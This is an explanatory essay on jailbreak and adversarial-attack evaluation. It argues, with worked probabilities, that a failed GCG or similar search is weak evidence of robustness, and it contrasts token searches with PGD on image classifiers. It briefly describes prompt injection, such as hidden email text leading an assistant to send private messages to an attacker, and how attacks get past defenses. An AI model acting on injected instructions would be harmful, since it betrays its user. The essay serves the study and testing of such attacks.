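# Why a failed jailbreak search is weak evidence that a language model is robust

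## Jailbreaks, tokens and tests of robustness

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Researchers look for jailbreaks to find out how well the refusals hold, often using a program that feeds the model one candidate prompt after another and keeps whatever works best. If the program finds a jailbreak, anyone can check it by running the prompt again and reading the answer. If it finds none, the result is harder to interpret, because the program may have missed a jailbreak or there may be none of that kind to find.

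Public safety ratings now include uncertain results like these. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything the testers tried, and FAR.AI reports finding no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different requests, for either model below an estimated $14,000. In December the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which published *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched a safety index, part of which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A good score on that part means that the model resisted the techniques tested.

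### How a language model reads and writes

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. Each token has a number, so the model receives text as a sequence of whole numbers. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as a mapping from such a sequence to a probability for each possible next token. Software generates an answer by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the end of the sequence and running the model again.

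The probability of a longer phrase follows by multiplication. For a phrase of three tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ after a prompt x,

p(y₁y₂y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂).

If the three factors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the model will produce the phrase with probability 0.018.

In a chatbot, the user's message is only part of the sequence. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, usually come first, and special markers separate one speaker's turn from the next. An ordinary user can write anything in the message but cannot change the rest.

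### Refusals and how attackers get around them

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of internet text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual next steps. The developer tunes the model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model toward answers with a high predicted score. If the people comparing answers prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse.

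When a model has learned to refuse this way, a harmful request makes the tokens that open a refusal very likely and those that open a helpful answer very unlikely. But the unlikely tokens keep some probability, and a different input can raise it. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% under a single reusable jailbreak.

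In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) distinguish malicious users, who want output that the developer forbids, from malicious third parties, who target an honest user. The third party uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will process. For example, hidden text in an email might direct an assistant with access to the user's mailbox to send private messages to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel.

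The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that training against attacks kept improving and that the success rates of prompt injections declined over time. But these rates, like those of jailbreaks, depend on the attacks that the testers used as well as on the model.

### What it means for a model to be robust

A threat model specifies which inputs attackers can send, what they know about the system, and the limits on their money, computing power and number of attempts. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights, the numbers set by training. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. Researchers call the cases in between gray-box. White-box access is a strong assumption for a commercial model whose weights are secret, but testers make it because, as Vassilev and colleagues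 explain, it shows how a system performs against a worst-case adversary.

A model is robust under a threat model if no input that the threat model allows produces the forbidden behavior. Write S for the set of allowed inputs, B for the set of forbidden outputs and f(x) for the model's output on input x. Robustness then means that

for every x in S, f(x) is not in B.

One successful prompt refutes the claim that a model is robust, but a failed prompt confirms it only for that prompt. Models often choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. To account for this, Carlini and colleagues suggest counting an input as harmful when the probability of a forbidden output exceeds some small threshold ε. In their own experiments, they removed the randomness so that each input had exactly one output.

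Robustness in this sense is much stricter than good behavior in ordinary use. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether research on attacking and defending language models is making progress, and they distinguish average-case from worst-case security. They accept that newer models may be harder to break on average but argue that worst-case robustness has barely improved.

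Testers usually summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of test goals on which they judge an attack to have succeeded, but their standards for success vary. For some goals, Zou and colleagues required the model to output an exact harmful text. For others, they accepted any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful instruction, which sometimes took a human judge to decide. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to propose swaps of single tokens and keeps the best swap it tries. On the exact texts, it succeeded for 57 of 100 goals against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. An older search method, AutoPrompt, succeeded for 3 with the same number of steps and of candidates per step, so a tester who had only AutoPrompt would have found the model nearly immune.

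Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker with time for a thousand attempts has a better chance of succeeding at least once.

An automated search also needs a finer score than success or failure, because almost every early candidate fails and the search has to rank those failures by how close they came. This score is called the loss, and the attack changes the prompt to reduce it. For jailbreaks, the loss is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with a chosen phrase of agreement, in the hope that a model that starts to comply will continue. In the example above, the phrase has probability 0.018,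 so the loss is −ln 0.018, or about 4.0. If a change to the prompt raises the first of the three factors from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability rises to 0.162 and the loss falls to about 1.8.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that number changed slightly. Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access.

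### Pixels and tokens

Much of the early work on such attacks dealt with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "dog". The attacker alters a picture of a cat so slightly that a person still sees a cat, but the classifier gives a different answer. In the simple threat model that Rando and colleagues cite, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

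Gradients work well for attacking image models. An image is a grid of brightness values, each of which can go up or down a little. A small enough change to these values changes the loss by a small and predictable amount, and the gradient gives the right direction for all of them at once. Digital images have only 256 brightness levels, but steps that fine cause little trouble. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps using the gradient and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed range.

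An attacker can replace a token with another one but can't adjust it slightly. Token numbers are only labels, so token 4,001 need not have anything in common with token 4,000. The model turns each token into a list of ordinary numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient there. This gradient predicts the effect of a small change to the embedding, but such a change generally produces a point that matches no token, which no user can type. Swapping tokens is a larger change, so Zou and colleagues use the gradient only as a rough guide to which swaps to try, then run the model on those swaps to measure the actual loss.

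Carlini and colleagues found this difference in a single study. They used two text attacks, each limited to 30 tokens, to try to make Vicuna, an open chatbot, produce a toxic phrase. Neither attack succeeded more than about 8% of the time. They then optimized the pixels of images given to models that accept both pictures and text, including one built on Vicuna, and this attack succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favors the image attack, because they let the pixels change by any amount and a picture has many more numbers to adjust than 30 tokens do. It also reflects the text attacks of early 2023. Later that year, GCG got a version of Vicuna to produce 88 of 100 exact harmful texts. That is a different task, but the result suggests that Vicuna was not robust to text attacks.

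A limit on pixel changes makes sense for image classifiers because an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog has not fooled a model that answers "dog". But harmful instructions are an unwanted output whatever the prompt looks like, and Rando and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks have no meaningful bound of this kind. Users can try role-play, long conversations or gibberish. A researcher who tests only one form of attack, such as adding 20 tokens to the end of a request, covers only a small part of what people can type.

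### The size of the search

Even that corner is enormous. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, often meaningless, that an attacker adds to a request. Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens. Assume a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each of the 20 positions can hold any of them, so the number of possible suffixes is

32,000²⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹⁰.

Their standard run had 500 steps with 512 candidates at each step, so it tried at most 500 × 512 = 256,000 suffixes, or about 2 in every 10⁸⁵ possible suffixes. That is fewer than the 20 × 31,999, or roughly 640,000, suffixes that differ from its starting suffix in exactly one token.

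These figures are from 2023, but the method is still in regular use. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents GCG as representative of token-level attacks and describes direct optimization over tokens as intractable. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls GCG a standard benchmark for language model safety.

Even a search this small can succeed if the loss reliably leads it to the inputs that work. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values. If an attack may change each value by up to 8 levels in either direction, there are 17³⁰⁷² allowed images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, far more than the number of suffixes. Yet Rando and colleagues report that automated attacks on images consistently found the worst case.

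A random search's chance of finding a jailbreak depends on how common jailbreaks are among the suffixes it samples. If one suffix in 10,000 is a jailbreak, 256,000 random guesses would find about 26, and finding none would be strong evidence that jailbreaks are rarer than that. Now suppose that 10⁷⁰ of the 20-token suffixes are jailbreaks. Even that many would be less than one suffix in 10²⁰, so the same number of random guesses would almost certainly miss them all. GCG uses its loss and gradient to guide the search, so it may do far better than random guessing, or no better if they guide it poorly.

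Carlini and colleagues thought their text attacks might have failed either because the models were robust or because the attacks were too weak to measure robustness. They warned that the failure "should not be seen as proof" that the models would stay harmless under attack. Searches have become stronger since then, but they still try only a tiny fraction of the inputs the threat model allows. A search that tries 256,000 candidates and finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness because it leaves the other 10⁹⁰ untested.

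## What a failed search can show

The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on the search's detection power, the probability that it finds a successful input when one exists. Failure is strong evidence that the model is robust if the search almost never misses such inputs, but very weak evidence if it usually does.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, puts numbers on this. A tester starts with some odds that the model is robust, meaning the probability that it is robust divided by the probability that it isn't. If the model is robust, the search is certain to fail. If it isn't, the search fails with probability 1 − power. The failure multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

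odds after the failure = odds before × 1 / (1 − power).

A confirmed jailbreak, by contrast, brings the odds to zero.

| Detection power | Factor | Robust, if 50% likely before | Robust, if 10% likely before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.11 | 1.12 | 53% | 11% |

The power in the last row is realistic. Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA, one of their two text attacks, on problems they knew had solutions, and it solved 11.1% of them.

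The last column is for testers who start out doubting that the model is robust. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a proposed defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. It argues that evaluators should assume at the start that the defense does not work, because an evaluation has to show that no attacker can succeed and most published defenses have later been broken by stronger attacks. For a tester this skeptical, a failed search makes robustness likely only if the search was very powerful.

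Zimmermann and colleagues point out that an attack's strength depends on the defense it faces. The same search could have a power of 0.99 against one model and 0.11 against another, so its record on earlier models is only a rough guide to its power against a new one.

### Complete and local search

Some searches have a power of exactly 1. The clearest examples come from logic, where SAT is the standard problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. *Complete Algorithms* (Darwiche and Pipatsrisawat, 2008) describes methods that always finish with the correct answer, so when one of them finds no solution, none exists.

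Local search lacks that guarantee. *Incomplete Algorithms* (Kautz, Sabharwal and Selman, 2008) describes GSAT, an early and influential example. GSAT starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips the variable that most reduces the number of unsatisfied conditions. After a preset number of flips, it starts again from a new random assignment. It either returns a solution or reports failure, but never reports that no solution exists. People still use such methods because they scale better on many large problems, as *Refutation by Randomised General Resolution* notes.

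GCG is a local search too. It changes one token at a time, much as GSAT changes one variable, and it uses the loss where GSAT uses the number of unsatisfied conditions. A complete search over suffixes is practical only when they are very short. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a tester could run the model on every one-token suffix and prove that none is a jailbreak for a given request, if the model's output is deterministic. There are about a billion two-token suffixes, as many candidates as 4,000 standard GCG runs would try. There are about 33 trillion three-token suffixes. For some models, a certificate (a mathematical guarantee) can rule out a whole set of inputs without running the model on each one.

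### When more runs help

A tester whose local search has failed can restart it from another point. Suppose that each run finds an existing solution with probability p, and that the runs miss independently, so that one miss makes the next no more likely. All k runs then miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives

power after k runs = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.11, ten runs have a power of 0.69 and forty runs have a power of 0.99.

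Hoos's *On the Run-time Behaviour of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms for SAT* gives a small problem on which restarts work well. It has five variables and 32 possible assignments, 8 of which are solutions. GSAT can never reach a solution from another 8, because it would have to flip two particular variables, and flipping either one alone leaves more clauses unsatisfied. It reaches a solution from the remaining 16 on its first flip. A random start therefore succeeds three times in four, and five independent starts have a 99.9% chance of finding a solution.

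Changing the method can be far more effective than repeating it. Hoos also ran a more refined local search, R-Novelty, 1,000 times on a planning problem that had a solution, for up to 100 million steps each time. It succeeded in 28 runs, while a version that made a random move in 1% of its steps succeeded in all 1,000, after about 8 million steps on average. A hundred independent runs of the original would have had about a 94% chance of finding a solution, but could have taken up to 10 billion steps.

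If a method misses the same cases every time, restarts add nothing. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with two older attacks, PEZ and GBDA, and gave each of the older attacks 16 random starting points per instruction. On 100 harmful instructions, neither got Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply. GCG succeeded on 56 of the same instructions with suffixes of the same length, so working suffixes existed for at least those 56, and all 16 starts of both older attacks missed them. A tester who had assumed that each start had an independent one-in-four chance of finding a working suffix if one existed would have calculated a 99% chance that at least one of the 16 would find it.

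Real cases are often a mixture. Suppose that half of all vulnerable models have a weakness that each run finds with probability 0.5, independently, and that the other half have a weakness that the method can never find. A single run has a power of 0.25. For k runs,

power = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ),

which is 0.4995 after ten runs and never reaches 0.5. From even odds, no number of failed runs can raise the probability of robustness above 67%. A tester who knew only the single-run figure of 0.25 and assumed independence would calculate a power of 0.94 after ten runs and conclude that the model was 95% likely to be robust.

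Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed Best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends random variations of a request until one works. The data covered 159 harmful requests and several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as it would if attempts were independent. The average failure rate across all requests usually fell much more slowly, because a small share of requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which was jailbroken on every request within the number of attempts allowed.

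*Escaping Alignment* (2026) treats this effect of averaging as well established, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for it. If the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, then the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large. The constant α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. At α = 0.4, a value from one of the paper's simulations, ten times as many attempts still leave 40% of the previously unbroken requests unbroken. Using the average chance of success in the formula for independent runs would therefore overstate the search's power.

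Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. But the forecast covers further attempts with the same attack on the same kind of request, and they warn that it may change if the requests do. It can't be used to predict how well a different attack would work.

### What random samples can rule out

If a share q of inputs jailbreak the model, n random draws all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so finding none multiplies the odds that the system never fails, rather than fails at that rate, by only about 1.001.

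The same million tests do show that failures are rare. To find the largest share of successful inputs that is reasonably compatible with zero hits, set the probability of missing them all to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n.

After n random draws without a hit, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the inputs succeed. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. This limit is above zero for any n, so random draws cannot show that no successful input exists.

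Suppose a tester draws 256,000 suffixes of 20 tokens at random and finds no jailbreak. The 95% upper confidence limit on the fraction of suffixes that are jailbreaks is then 3/256,000, or about one in 85,000. Of the 1.3 × 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, as many as 1.5 × 10⁸⁵ could still be jailbreaks.

Software testers face the same problem with fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what assurance a fuzzing campaign provides if it finds no bugs. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the residual risk from the probability that the next generated input will reveal something new, such as a path through the program that no earlier input took. In one campaign, this probability was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ after 100 hours, or one new path per 50 million inputs. That estimate applies to inputs the fuzzer generates, but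 an attacker can choose very different ones.

Each step of GCG starts from the best suffix of the step before, so its 256,000 candidates are close variants of one another rather than random draws. A run may spend all its steps on similar suffixes, none of which are jailbreaks, even if jailbreaks are common elsewhere. The 3/n rule assumes independent random draws, so a failed GCG run doesn't even establish that fewer than one suffix in 85,000 is a jailbreak.

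### From a high loss to a robust model

Anyone who concludes from a failed token search that a model is robust moves through four statements:

1. The search did not reach a low loss.
2. No input in the searched set has a low loss.
3. No input in the searched set produces a harmful output.
4. No input that the threat model allows produces a harmful output.

Only the first is an observation. Each of the others needs its own support.

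A search can finish with a high loss even though inputs with a low loss exist. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat produce exact harmful texts, PEZ and GBDA finished with average losses of 4.5 and 5.0. GCG reached 0.3 with the same number of tokens and steps. The higher losses reflected the limits of PEZ and GBDA, but a tester without GCG would have had no way of knowing that. GCG may also have missed inputs with even lower losses.

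Even if every input in the set has a high loss, some may still be jailbreaks. The usual loss measures how likely the model is to begin with one chosen phrase, but a model can comply without using that phrase, or begin with a warning and then comply. Zou and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They don't aim for one complete harmful answer because many other answers would serve the attacker just as well, and the model may be more likely to give one of those.

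The largest inference is from the searched set to all allowed inputs. After GCG's suffixes failed to elicit some behaviors from GPT-3.5, one of the researchers elicited nearly all of them by spending up to 30 seconds rewording each request. Newer models may resist such quick rewording, but the search had varied only the suffix, so its failures didn't show whether other wordings of the request would work.

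These gaps reduce the detection power. Suppose that a vulnerable model has a jailbreak in the searched set with probability 0.5, that at least one such jailbreak has a low loss with probability 0.8, and that the search then finds it with probability 0.9. Leaving aside lucky hits on jailbreaks with a high loss, the power to detect that the model is vulnerable at all is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

If the model is initially as likely to be robust as not, a failed search raises the probability that it is robust to 61%. That probability would have been 91% if the tester had used 0.9, the search's power to find low-loss jailbreaks in the set.

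### Many failures together

How strongly several failed attacks support robustness depends on whether the attacks miss independently. Suppose five attacks each have a power of 0.5, and the model had even odds of being robust before testing. If the attacks miss independently, their combined power is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97, and five failures raise the probability of robustness to 97%. If all five miss the same vulnerable models, the combined power is still 0.5 and the probability rises only to 67%.

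Attacks that look different often miss the same weaknesses. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues warn against counting nearly identical attacks separately, such as two well-known image attacks that differ in little more than their starting point. They recommend adding attacks that work without gradients, and even random search. They also warn against testing a defense with the attack used to train it, since training may have defeated that attack without removing the weakness. A similar problem arises whenever a developer adjusts a defense until every attack on a public list fails. Those attacks all fail because the defense was adjusted to stop them, which may not have made the model robust.

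*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language model defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Against two designed to keep a model on its user's task, a fixed collection of prompt injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search that the researchers adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 95% of the time. The fixed collection contained many prompts, but none was adapted to the defense being tested, so their failures were far from independent.

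Another failed attack adds evidence of robustness only if that attack can succeed where earlier ones failed. Suppose testers run two attacks on models known to be vulnerable, and the second succeeds on half of the models the first missed. If both then fail on a new model, the second failure doubles the odds of robustness again. If the second attack had succeeded on none of the models the first missed, its failure would add nothing. A long list of failures is persuasive when the attacks have repeatedly caught what the others missed, on models and defenses similar to those being tested, and when people who know the defense have tried to adapt the attacks to it.

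## Why projected gradient descent serves as a reference attack for images

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers, has a better record than any token search. Researchers have compared its results with exact answers, restarted it from a very large number of points and run it alongside unrelated attacks. On many networks it finds most of the inputs that fool the classifier, and when it fails badly, simple tests usually expose the failure. Testers therefore trust it to come close to the worst case and use it as a reference attack, treating a network's resistance to it as strong evidence of robustness.

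### How the attack works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of robust training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the classifier's weights. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from the set Δ of changes the threat model allows, such as all those that alter each pixel by at most ε. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, so an image attacker tries to raise the loss, whereas the jailbreak searches described earlier are designed to lower theirs. E is the average over images. The attacker picks the change that gives the highest loss for each image, and the developer picks the weights that minimize the average of those losses.

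The attack searches for the inner maximum, the highest loss that any allowed change to the image can produce. If that loss is low, no allowed change fools the classifier. But the loss depends on hundreds or thousands of pixel values and has many local maxima, points from which no small change raises it further. A search that only moves uphill can stop at a local maximum well below the true one.

PGD starts at a random point in the allowed region and repeats one update:

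xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope in the gradient ∇ₓL, so every pixel moves by the same step α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has passed the limit to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit ε is 0.03 and the step is 0.02. If the slope is positive at both steps, the pixel moves to 0.52, then to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53.

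Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, in which they attacked the training images and taught the network to label the altered versions correctly. They tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.3. After ordinary training, their network labeled 99.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 6.4% after an attack that takes a single gradient step. After adversarial training, it labeled 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they tried.

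### 100,000 restarts per image

The 89.3% means little if PGD tends to stop at low local maxima. To check, Mądry and colleagues took images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and ran PGD 20 times on each image from random points around it. The loss rose quickly and leveled off after a few steps, and runs on the same image ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10.

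They then took five images from each dataset and restarted PGD 100,000 times on each, against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The runs had reached many different maxima, since their end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them. These maxima were nearly equal in height, so a run reached about the same loss whichever one it found.

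They concluded from this that methods using only gradients can reliably solve the inner problem in practice. They also conjectured that no other attack using gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find much higher maxima than PGD. In support, they reported that networks trained against PGD also withstood a range of other attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find them.

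Because the restarts were independent random draws, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points around each image lead PGD to a loss far above the cluster. An input at a peak that PGD reaches less often than that would fool the classifier just as well.

A slightly higher loss can also be enough to change the label. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, an attack with one start of 40 steps left 93.2% of images correctly labeled, while one with 20 starts of 100 steps left 89.3%. The shorter attack therefore found fewer than 60% of the vulnerable images that the longer one found.

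Theory explains only part of this behavior. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that projected gradient ascent quickly gets close to a local maximum of the loss in a sufficiently wide two-layer network, if the allowed change to the input and the steps are small. Their proof covers untrained networks with random weights, and it doesn't show that the local maximum is close to the highest one.

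### Comparing PGD with exact answers

For small networks, researchers can compute the worst case exactly and count what PGD misses. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) did this for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the set of units with positive inputs is fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear, and standard software can solve it exactly.

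Suppose a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Tjeng and colleagues describe its output h with a switch a, which is either 0 or 1, and four conditions:

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a is 1, the first and last conditions force h to equal z. If a is 0, the middle two force h to equal 0. The software then looks for switch settings and an allowed image that together produce a wrong label. The search is complete, so given enough time its detection power is 1.

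Each unit whose on-or-off state is undetermined can double the work, but most units stay on or stay off under small changes to an image. In one network with 4,804 units, an average of about 121 per image were undetermined, and each image took 3.5 seconds.

The table gives results for four networks with the same architecture, each trained on MNIST for a different limit. The error rates include images that the network misclassified before any change. The last two columns follow from the others.

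| Limit per pixel | Error, no attack | Error, PGD | Error, exact | PGD's detection power | Share of PGD survivors that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.89 | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 0.82 | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 0.79 | 96.0% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 0.57 | 84% |

On the first network, with a limit of 0.1, PGD is close to optimal, and an image that survives it is almost certainly robust, partly because so few images are vulnerable. On the last network, with a limit of 0.4, PGD misses more than four in ten of the vulnerable images, so a tester relying on it would put the network's accuracy under attack at 61% when it is 51%.

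Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which images PGD missed when it had a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when a small change was enough to fool the network, but it did much worse when the smallest successful change was close to the limit. They suggested that successful images fill less of the allowed region in those cases, so fewer starting points lead to one. More restarts would catch some of the missed cases. But they pointed out that someone could train a network to have many vulnerabilities near the limit, and it would look robust when tested with PGD.

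In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with vulnerabilities hidden from PGD. They picked an altered version of an image and trained the network to get it wrong, while training it to withstand PGD everywhere else. They made the network score the wrong label only slightly higher than the right one, because a large gap made the altered image easier for attacks to find. They then discarded every case where a stronger attack succeeded, which left 206 hidden failures in 26 networks. So the isolated maxima that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out do exist, at least in networks trained to have them.

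Zhou and colleagues wanted the networks to test verifiers, which are programs meant to prove robustness. The hidden failures exposed bugs in three leading verifiers. In a 2023 competition, one verifier's reported proofs for an entire set of problems later turned out to be invalid. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), that year's contest included problems with planted failures for this reason. An exact method is a good check on PGD only if its software is correct.

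### Defenses that broke the gradient

PGD has failed far more badly on some proposed defenses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the images that fool the classifier.

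Some defenses process the image in a way that leaves no usable gradient. Rounding pixel values is one example, since a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran such defenses as designed but calculated the gradient as if the processing left the image unchanged. This approximation works because the processed image looks much like the original. Other defenses add randomness, which makes the gradient from a single run unreliable, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many runs. A few defenses pass the image through a long chain of calculations that makes the gradient vanish or explode, so the attackers searched over a different set of variables.

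The new attacks completely defeated six of the seven defenses that obfuscated gradients, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defenses that didn't obfuscate gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not disprove the robustness originally claimed for it.

Even without an unusual defense, a poor choice of loss or step size can ruin the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Its gradient is

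−(1 − p)∇z + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where z is the classifier's score for the correct label and the sum runs over the wrong labels i, with probabilities pᵢ and scores zᵢ. When the classifier is extremely confident, p is almost 1 and every pᵢ is almost 0, so the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant has this effect without changing a single label.

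Croce and Hein replaced this loss with one based on ratios of differences between scores, which such a multiplication doesn't affect. They also wrote Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The choice of loss could greatly affect the result. One CIFAR-10 model was still 89.48% accurate when Auto-PGD used the usual loss, but its accuracy fell to zero when Auto-PGD used the new loss and targeted nine wrong labels in turn.

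Croce and Hein's test suite, AutoAttack, combines Auto-PGD under both losses with two other attacks. One looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the other, Square Attack, is a random search that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as vulnerable if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the suite with the same settings on 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8.

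These results discredit many evaluations that used PGD, but they also show that PGD can work well. For the one model whose accuracy did not fall, the original evaluation had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of its result. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a much smaller drop than for many newer defenses.

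One MNIST model in the study was proven to keep at least 93.32% accuracy under any allowed change. AutoAttack's four attacks together lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so they missed at most 0.64% of the images. The model was right on 98.38% before the attack, so the suite's detection power was at least 0.87.

### Why these failures were easy to notice

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a broken gradient attack:

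- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- The attack fails on some images even when it may change them without limit.
- Random guessing finds successful images that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit on changes does not raise the success rate.

An attack that always finds the worst case could not produce any of these signs. An attacker who knows the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so the better-informed attack should never do worse. A higher limit allows every change that a lower one does, so raising the limit should never make the attack less successful. Mądry and colleagues observed that if each pixel may change by more than half its range, the attacker can turn every picture into the same gray square. No classifier can label all of those pictures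 correctly, so if a model still seems robust, the attack is faulty.

Testers can therefore catch a broken attack without knowing where the successful images are. But the absence of all five signs does not prove that the attack works, because some defenses obfuscate gradients without producing any of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defenses that inject noise into the network.

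### Five checks for a reference attack

The evidence for and against PGD suggests five checks that any attack should pass before testers treat its failure as strong evidence:

1. Restarts from different points give nearly the same result.
2. More computation changes the result little.
3. The attack always succeeds when testers lift the limit on changes.
4. Exact methods, or attacks that work in an unrelated way, agree with it.
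5. The same settings work across many models.

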